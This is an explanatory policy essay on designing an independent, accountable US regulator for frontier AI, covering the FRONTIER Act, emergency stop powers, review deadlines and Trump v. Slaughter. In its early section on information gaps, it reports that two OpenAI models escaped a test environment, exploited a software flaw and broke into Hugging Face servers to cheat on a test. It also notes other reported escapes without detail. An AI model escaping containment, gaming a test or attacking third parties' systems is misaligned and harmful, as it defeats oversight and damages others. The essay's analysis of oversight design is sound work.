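# How to design an independent and accountable regulator for frontier AI

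## What a credible AI regulator has to achieve

A frontier AI regulator is a public body that oversees the companies building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or carry out tasks on the web because it is trained on very broad collections of data instead of for one job. As better models appear, a law on frontier AI will cover different products from one year to the next. The United States, the European Union and Britain all have public bodies that work on these models. Each is part of the ordinary government administration, and only the European one can order a company to take a model off the market.

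*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting a catastrophic cyberattack and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during development, so many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a particular model has them. The paper acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise to put into a regulation.

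A handful of companies, called developers from here on, train these models and would be subject to the regulator's rules. In October 2026 senior Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), the letter asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. The companies hold this information, so members of Congress had to ask them for it.

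### Why the regulator depends on the companies

A regulated firm knows more than its regulator about its own systems and risks, which economists call an information asymmetry. Every regulator faces some of it. A bank, for example, knows its own loans better than its supervisor does. But a car-safety agency can at least buy a car and crash-test it. The US highway safety agency does roughly that and publishes the results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An unreleased AI model is held on its developer's computers, and outsiders can examine it only if the developer gives them access.

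*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three current or former policy advisers, describes how developers give some testers access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The article adds that there is no settled science of testing for these models. Models outgrow the standard tests, and a certificate may no longer describe a system that changes the day after it is issued. A regulator that doubts what a developer tells it therefore has no agreed procedure for checking.

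In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test that OpenAI had set them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the EU's AI Act into law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. However, the EU's power to demand information from developers began only on 2 August, some days after the news broke. The episode is therefore good evidence of the information gap between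 developers and regulators, but it does little to show whether the new powers will narrow it.

A regulator also depends on people who can test a frontier model in a scientifically valid way. Few specialists can do this, and the Council on Foreign Relations article finds that their expertise has increasingly gathered in private companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows that a state can hire such people, but that it has to draw on AI companies to find them. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The 2023 paper that argued for regulating frontier AI also had contributors employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

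### Capture, politicisation and the trade between them

Capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials who rely on a company for data, spend their working weeks with its engineers and may one day want a job there can come, in good faith, to see risk as the company sees it. Politicisation occurs when a regulator's decisions serve the government of the day. A government might press the regulator to approve a political ally's model quickly, or to delay one from a company that has criticised the government.

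A defence against either can make the other worse. Suppose an agency must decide whether a developer may release a model that its testers think could help criminals break into hospital networks. The minister wants the model released before an election. If the minister can dismiss the agency's head at will, the head has a strong reason to agree. The obvious remedy is removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. The minister then has to accept the agency's answer.

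In a second version of the case, the rule is in place, but the agency's head has spent four years in meetings with the developer. The agency accepts the developer's test results because its own staff cannot reproduce them, and the head approves the model over the testers' objections. The minister is right to be alarmed but can do very little, because the rule restricts ministers even when they have good reason to intervene.

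Suppose instead that the government controls the agency closely, so that elected politicians can correct any drift towards industry. Testers who see ministers' aides soften their findings start to leave, and developers are the employers most eager to hire them. After a few years, the agency has obedient officials but nobody able to check a developer's figures. It then takes those figures on trust, so political control has indirectly made it dependent on industry.

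CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, already raises both fears. It came under closer White House direction in the autumn of 2026. Critics told ABC News that the administration might be politicising the centre's work and that its findings could be softened to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The prospect of more money deserves some weight, because a tester without funds depends even more on developers.

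So protecting the regulator's leaders from removal is not enough. An agency that ministers cannot overrule needs other checks on its closeness to industry: its own expert staff, decisions that outsiders can inspect and challenge, and limits on the jobs its officials may take after they leave.

### Independence, accountability and contestability

A public agency is independent if neither elected politicians nor the industry it regulates can dictate its individual decisions. Politicians still write the agency's law, appoint its leaders and vote on its budget, and companies still argue their case to it. An agency that ministers cannot control, but that sees only what developers choose to show it, meets half of this definition at best.

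Accountability is the agency's duty to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a legislature that can amend the law governing it or an auditor who can expose waste. Accountability is compatible with independence, as many central banks show when they set interest rates without taking instructions and then defend their choices before a parliamentary committee.

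Contestability is narrower and more often missing. It is the ability of affected people, not only regulated firms, to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. In the hospital case, the agency's head may testify to the legislature every spring, which makes the agency accountable for its general record. But if the hospitals believe the approval was a mistake and have nowhere to object, they cannot contest it, although the developer may well be able to, because it has lawyers and an obvious legal interest. Since August 2026 anyone may report a suspected breach by a developer to the EU's AI Office, according to 高, but a complaint is a challenge only if somebody has to answer it and has the authority to reverse the decision.

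### Advising, testing and forbidding

Public bodies concerned with frontier AI differ most in what they can make a developer do. An advisory body writes reports that ministers and companies may ignore. One example is President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, from which he has commissioned a report on AI risks.

A testing body, such as Britain's institute, examines the models themselves and tells governments, developers or the public what it found. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained soon after the institute's creation that it "is not a regulator" and that it meant its evaluations as early warnings, not as judgments that a system is safe or unsafe. Such a body can still have influence, and the institute describes its access to unreleased models as a way to support companies' own safety decisions. This kind of body is weak because it needs companies' consent.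 Without lobbying anybody, a company that grants access one release at a time can punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model.

A regulator with the power to forbid can enforce its decisions by law. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the EU's powers escalate. The AI Office can first demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if needed. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

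The more power a regulator has, the more safeguards it needs. Nobody gains much from capturing a committee whose reports have no legal effect, but developers and politicians both have reason to pressure a regulator that can keep a product worth billions off the market. Its mistakes also matter more, since a needless ban deprives the public of a useful model and a wrong approval may do far more harm.

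The existing bodies are these:

- CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department and has no power to block them.
- The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, as EP Think Tank (2026) notes, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and tests models without power over their release.
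- Among the US states, California passed a law in 2025 under which developers report serious safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's RAISE Act of the same year provides for an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services.

Funding and staffing do not match legal powers. According to ABC News, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The British institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, though it has no power to prohibit anything. The AI Office has that power, but only just over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, according to the Commission's reply to a member of parliament in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the unit's staff at 36.

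### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only engage informally with developers. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, a few days after amendments came into force extending its remit to AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The United States instead chose a voluntary approach. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the text, its evaluation measures or a starting date. In September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary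 pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply. By then parts of the industry wanted firmer oversight, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded standards body under government supervision.

Most voters in a Reuters poll published in October also said that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, expects to give them new power over investigations, spending and nominations. The result is hard to call a mandate for an AI agency, because Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

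The new Congress begins in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. She will also pursue legislation to make clear that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police developers. Claims Journal describes no other call for an agency. Trahan's testing bill would raise the same design questions as an agency, because someone would have to choose the experts, decide what counts as passing and act when a model fails.

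It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Hashim expects a strong bill, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass within the first few months of 2027. Claims Journal reports that the odds are steep while Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, remains in office. The likely seat numbers support the more cautious view. On Hashim's morning-after count, the Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then be four votes short of the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills, and 11 senators and 29 representatives short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A bill would need either the president's signature or many Republicans to vote against him, unless Democrats attached it to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the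 investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could produce the missing support. Legislators who create a regulator in the weeks after a disaster will have little time to think about its design, and a court ruling on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies has made one part of that design harder.

Anyone drafting such a body, or judging someone else's draft, has six things to design:

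- a mandate that states what the regulator is for and what it may order
- a legal form that settles who appoints its leaders, who can remove them and whether industry has any part in running it
- routes by which affected people can challenge its decisions
- staffing and money, so that it can check a developer's claims for itself
- impartiality rules for officials and for the outside evaluators they hire
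- channels to the people inside the firms who see a problem first

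## Writing the mandate and the powers

A regulator's mandate is the part of its founding law that sets its purpose, whom it oversees and what it may order. No American statute yet sets one for frontier AI, but Congress has several drafts. The most detailed is a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors from both parties, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a much broader House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan had published in June.

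Other proposals followed, including Trahan's plan for expert testing. On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican released the outline of a SAFE AI Act. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office presented it as a basis for further comment in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a blueprint in June. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the next Congress will have to start again, drawing on these texts.

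### Which firms and models are covered

Most drafts identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places the strictest duties on its developer. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over scope look small but have often held up legislation.

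The FRONTIER Act places more duties on developers with more revenue and AI spending. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it by the time of release and tell the government about a serious incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must submit to continuing assessment by a government-licensed private verifier.

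Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs a safety framework and an audit only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would have to report incidents but would need neither. The June draft was weaker still, because it did not count a company with $50 million of revenue or less as a frontier developer at all. Anthropic's blueprint would cover the laboratory, because it applies to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, with the computing threshold set at 10²⁵ (Quartz, 2026). A model can be dangerous before it earns anything, so spending alone should be enough for a developer to be covered.

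Any computing threshold will become outdated, because better training methods get more capability out of the same amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act requires the official in charge to review its thresholds every two years and take such advances into account, but allows that official only to raise them. If a new technique let a company use just 5 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model that could help make a biological weapon, the official could not lower the threshold to cover that model unless Congress amended the law.

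The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A legislative veto over any reduction, as in Europe, would protect small companies from an official who wants more power, as the American one-way rule does, but would also let the regulator lower the threshold as the technology changes.

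### A single aim

The June draft would have written CAISI into law with several purposes, including to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI and to measure and mitigate risks to national security. A director with both duties could cite one or the other to justify whatever they decided about a doubtful model, and nobody could easily show that the director had failed.

The FRONTIER Act leaves out CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes an officer who writes the rules, receives incident reports and licenses the private verifiers. The bill creates this office in one line of its definitions, with no statement of purpose and no funding. The officer would belong to a department whose founding statute charges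 it with fostering and promoting American commerce. In June, the House Science Committee passed a separate bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, the department would have two AI safety offices, and the FRONTIER Act does not specify how they would divide the work.

The bill's safety standard also retains the promotional aim. A private verifier must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh the remaining risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Under this test, a model with larger anticipated benefits is allowed to carry a larger risk of catastrophe. The developer is also best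 placed to estimate those benefits and has a strong incentive to estimate them generously.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen when one body both promotes an industry and polices it. The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 a blowout on the rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated found that revenue had become the agency's dominant objective, and that its oversight had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper and riskier water. Before the blowout, the rig's crew had misread a pressure test of whether the well was sealed, and the agency had no rule on how to carry out that test. Within a month of the explosion, the Interior Secretary ordered the agency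 split into separate bodies for leasing, revenue collection and safety.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident of March 2011 concluded that the agency and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency did not make Tepco fix the problem, and the 2011 tsunami cut the power, which led to three meltdowns. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. In 2012, Japan replaced the agency with a regulator outside the economy ministry.

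Neither case proves that the double mission caused the disaster, because both agencies also had too little expertise and were too close to the companies. Giving an agency a single aim does not fix either problem. Congress removed promoting air travel from the main duties of the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996, but the agency still let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Still, the investigations of the two earlier cases found that officials had put off safety work they had the power to do, and a conflicting mission gives officials a respectable reason to do that.

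An AI regulator's purpose clause could therefore be a single sentence telling it to reduce the risk that frontier models cause deaths, injuries or damage on a large scale. The agency would still have to consider the burden its orders impose, so that it doesn't ban something for little benefit. Another body would help companies sell AI. The EU has not separated these jobs, since its AI Office also runs programmes to encourage Europeans to develop and adopt AI.

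### From demanding information to stopping a release

Regulators rarely need their strongest power if they have good intermediate ones. The EU's AI Office can demand documents or order a model's withdrawal, but it can also appoint outside experts to test the model. Before ordering anything, it may open a "structured dialogue" in which a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer that refuses to let the office test its model risks the same fine as one that breaks the rules.

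The FRONTIER Act has strong reporting requirements. Large developers must summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, so the government would learn about models that are not on sale. Verifiers must report on the very large developers at least twice a year, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. However, the bill does not provide for the government to test a model itself, so an official who distrusts a verifier's report can only order another assessment from a verifier.

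The bill is weaker on ordering repairs. If a verifier recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not require the developer to make the fix, although the Under Secretary's regulations might. A developer can be taken to court for breaking its own safety framework, but it chooses the risk thresholds in that framework, subject to whatever minimum the Under Secretary sets. In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate about this kind of arrangement. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

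The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which may cover more than disasters that are days away. The government could argue that a model that can already help a terrorist build a weapon poses a present risk, even if no terrorist has tried. The developer would answer that this reading gives the word "imminent" no effect. Whoever revises the bill should settle the question in the text rather than leave it to a court.

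Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face to the government within 72 hours, because a loss of control is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. But the damage was far below $1 billion, so to justify an emergency order the Secretary would have needed evidence that the models could do something much worse. After the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A containment rule could require a secure test environment before anything escapes, which an emergency order cannot do.

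The bill would also make emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause responds to events in June, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Without a statute, such a scheme has no published test for developers to meet and no written finding that anyone can check. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding for a final order, publication of that order and notice to Congress within three days. An official could still try to avoid the clause by giving another reason for a restriction.

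Anthropic has proposed two different versions of the stop power. Its June framework would let governments block or deter releases that carry a significant risk of catastrophic harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics quoted by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied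 that the draft's language on overriding state laws was imprecise and would change, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the administration had restricted Anthropic's models four months earlier. But a model that criminals are using to attack hospitals can do great damage while lawyers prepare a petition. The FRONTIER Act goes to the other extreme and lets courts review the provisional first stage of an order, which can last 45 days, only on constitutional grounds. A better rule would let the regulator stop a model at once but require a judge's approval within perhaps ten days. That would be fast enough for an emergency, and an order issued to punish a political enemy would not last long.

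The SAFE AI Act outline includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If both that bill and the FRONTIER Act became law, Homeland Security would depend on Commerce for the incident reports it would need to decide when to act.

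The EU could fine a developer that breaks its obligations up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary limit is $1 million for each day of a violation, so a breach would have to last 600 days to incur the same fine. The limit rises to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and individuals who do so deliberately face up to ten years in prison. Anthropic's June framework ties civil penalties to worldwide revenue and raises them for repeated violations, which would work better against fast-growing companies.

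### The deadline, and what happens when it passes

A review with no time limit lets an agency block a product by never deciding, so most drafters include a deadline. The rule for missed deadlines can matter more than the length of the review. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by statute. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it ran out of time for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with releases.

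Suppose a proper review takes six evaluators 30 days, the deadline is also 30 days, and the agency has twelve evaluators. Working as two teams with no breaks, they can complete about 24 reviews a year. If five developers each release four models a year, the agency needs 20 reviews and appears to have enough people. But developers watch one another and tend to release at the same time. When four models arrive on the same day, the two teams can finish only two reviews before the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the other two models go on sale unreviewed. If it counts as refusal, the agency reviews all four, and two reach the market a month late.

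The agency's head might avoid both results by assigning three evaluators to each model. All four reviews would then meet the deadline with only half the necessary work done, and the annual report would show a perfect record. Incomplete reviews are harder to detect than missed deadlines. A developer with a doubtful model would also have a reason to submit it in a busy month.

American drug regulation offers some evidence of how deadlines affect reviewers. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by a set date. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5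 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label.

Few drugs are withdrawn, so the 5.5 is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed the data in a letter to the journal that summer, and Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors but stood by their main conclusion. In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Part of the pattern may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because drugs approved after the deadline should then have done at least as badly, and they were in the comparison group.

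When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. The reviewers in these studies were responding to a target and to the embarrassment of missing it. OpenAI's proposal would put more pressure on evaluators, because if they missed a deadline, the model would be released before the government had finished checking it.

Faster reviews also do a great deal of good. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. Their estimate covers the whole law, including the fees that paid for extra reviewers. It is a good argument for giving an agency enough staff to work quickly, but it does not show that approval should be automatic when reviewers miss a deadline.

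Proposals differ widely on who can stop a model and what happens if that authority does nothing. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a Senate bill at one end of the range. The bill would bar the sale of any advanced system until it met federal safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy.

| Text | Who can stop a model | If that authority does nothing |
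|---|---|---|
| Senate bill of 2025 | Department of Energy, by withholding approval | The model stays off the market |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, after a breach or a serious risk | The model stays on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The model stays on the market, and any existing order lapses |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody in government | The developer may release the model when the review period ends |
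| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | The model stays on the market |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional emergency order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. If the developer waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, five days remain to issue a final order. If the hearing runs late, the provisional order expires, no final order can replace it, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A disorganised department could therefore accidentally let restrictions on a dangerous model lapse. Keeping the order in force until the Secretary rules, while letting the developer ask a judge to end it, would remove that danger.

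The bill's most demanding duty has the same problem. Very large developers do not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but if the new office is late, the duty is delayed, and if it never licenses anyone, the duty never begins. The bill's ban on state rules about frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports has no such condition, so it could block a state's audit law while no federal audit duty was in force.

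The SAFE AI Act's sponsors avoid this by treating their rules as a minimum that states may add to. The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws than the FRONTIER Act does, but only for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state law. Congress could address part of this objection by letting state rules stand until the federal office has licensed its first verifiers and published its standards.

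For the few models above the highest threshold, the evidence favours barring release until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. The agency would need to face consequences for missing the deadline, but ones that don't put an unchecked model on the market. For example, it might have to explain each late review to the legislature, or the developer might be able to ask a court to order a decision within days.

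### Does an unused power count?

Some critics doubt that a stop power is worth much until somebody has used or rehearsed it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management site, asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures that the new California and federal proposals assume. The Deepwater Horizon spill shows why the question matters. The Minerals Management Service had approved BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, even though it listed walruses among the local wildlife, where none live, and named as an expert contact a scientist who had died several years earlier. Anyone who had run a serious exercise with the plan would have noticed these errors.

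A regulator's power to issue orders can work even if it is never used, because a developer that expects an order may fix its model or delay its release. An outsider therefore can't tell from the number of orders whether a regulator that has never issued one is very effective or completely ineffective. Judging the regulator by whether it has used the power would also be a mistake, because an agency that felt it had to prove itself would be tempted to look for a convenient target, probably a company with few political allies.

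Rehearsals give most of the same information at much lower cost. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. An AI regulator could send each developer a yearly practice order. The developer would have to show, on a copy of the model that serves no customers, who can cut off access and how quickly. It would also have to list everywhere the model is stored and name the hospitals and utilities that would lose a service they depend on. The regulator's staff would have to write a finding from real test results and have it ready for a court within the legal time limit. The Kill Switch Act would provide a basis for such exercises, since it requires developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

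A rehearsal would also show where the stop power would not work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run a copy, and an order to the developer cannot bring those copies back. The regulator can stop such a model only before publication, but most of the American proposals would allow publication before any official had decided whether the model was safe.

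### The objection that licensing stalls useful technology

American nuclear power is the usual example of the dangers of prior approval. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, a conflict Congress ended in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with safety as its main job. Critics point out how few reactors have both entered and completed its licensing process since then. They argue that an agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity will always ask for more studies. An AI regulator with the single aim recommended above would have the same incentive.

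The evidence is less clear than the critics suggest. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The company building the newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The first of the two reactors then took eleven years to start working, largely because of construction problems and the bankruptcy of its main supplier. But four years is a long time to wait for a licence, and changes to safety requirements can raise construction costs long after the regulator grants one.

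Politicians have responded to the critics by moving back towards a double mission and tight deadlines. A 2024 law required the commission to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to write rules setting an 18-month deadline for its decisions on new reactors. Reactors take so long to build that the effects of these changes on safety will not be visible for years.

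For AI, a licence that took four years to get would amount to a ban, since developers replace their models every few months. The objection is therefore strong against a broad licensing law, especially one that covered small companies building products on other people's models. It is much weaker against a 30-day review of perhaps 20 models a year from five very rich developers. Delaying a useful medical model by a month would still do harm, and the agency should have to take that into account. The law could require it to publish how long each review took and how many of those days it spent waiting for the developer's answers, so that the legislature could see who was causing the delay.

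## Choosing a legal form that resists political pressure

Lawmakers in many countries have given regulators some independence from the government of the day, so that officials can reach unwelcome conclusions without losing their jobs. In the United States, a June 2026 court ruling removed the main support for that independence at almost every federal agency.

### How lawmakers usually build independence

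The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has the standard American design. It has seats for five commissioners, so a politician who wants a particular decision has to win over several people. No more than three may come from the same party, and the others have a reason to expose an improper favour. Commissioners serve seven-year terms that end in different years. Until 2026 the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

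The length of members' terms determines how quickly a new president can appoint a majority. About three of the FTC's five seats come open during a four-year presidential term. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a president would need most of two presidential terms to appoint four of the seven.

Congress often creates independent agencies without giving them their own source of funding. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own earnings, but the FTC depends on an annual budget that the White House helps prepare and Congress votes on.

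### What the Supreme Court took away

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and struck down the FTC's removal protection.

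Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. Presidents need subordinates to carry out the laws, he argued, and those subordinates use the president's power, not their own. If a president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against the president's wishes. Roberts also cited the First Congress, which in 1789 treated the dismissal of department heads as the president's right. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld removal protection at the FTC because it considered the agency's work partly legislative and partly judicial.

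Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution leaves the question open and that the debates of 1789 settled much less than Roberts claimed. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to create dozens of agencies. She also pointed out that the other safeguards are much weaker without removal protection. A president can end a seven-year term within weeks and can defeat party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party, and the FTC had two commissioners left when she wrote.

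The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* considered the FTC executive because it has three powers. It writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides their cases itself, and takes companies to court. A frontier AI regulator that could set standards and punish developers would have at least two of these powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect members of any commission with such powers from being fired without cause.

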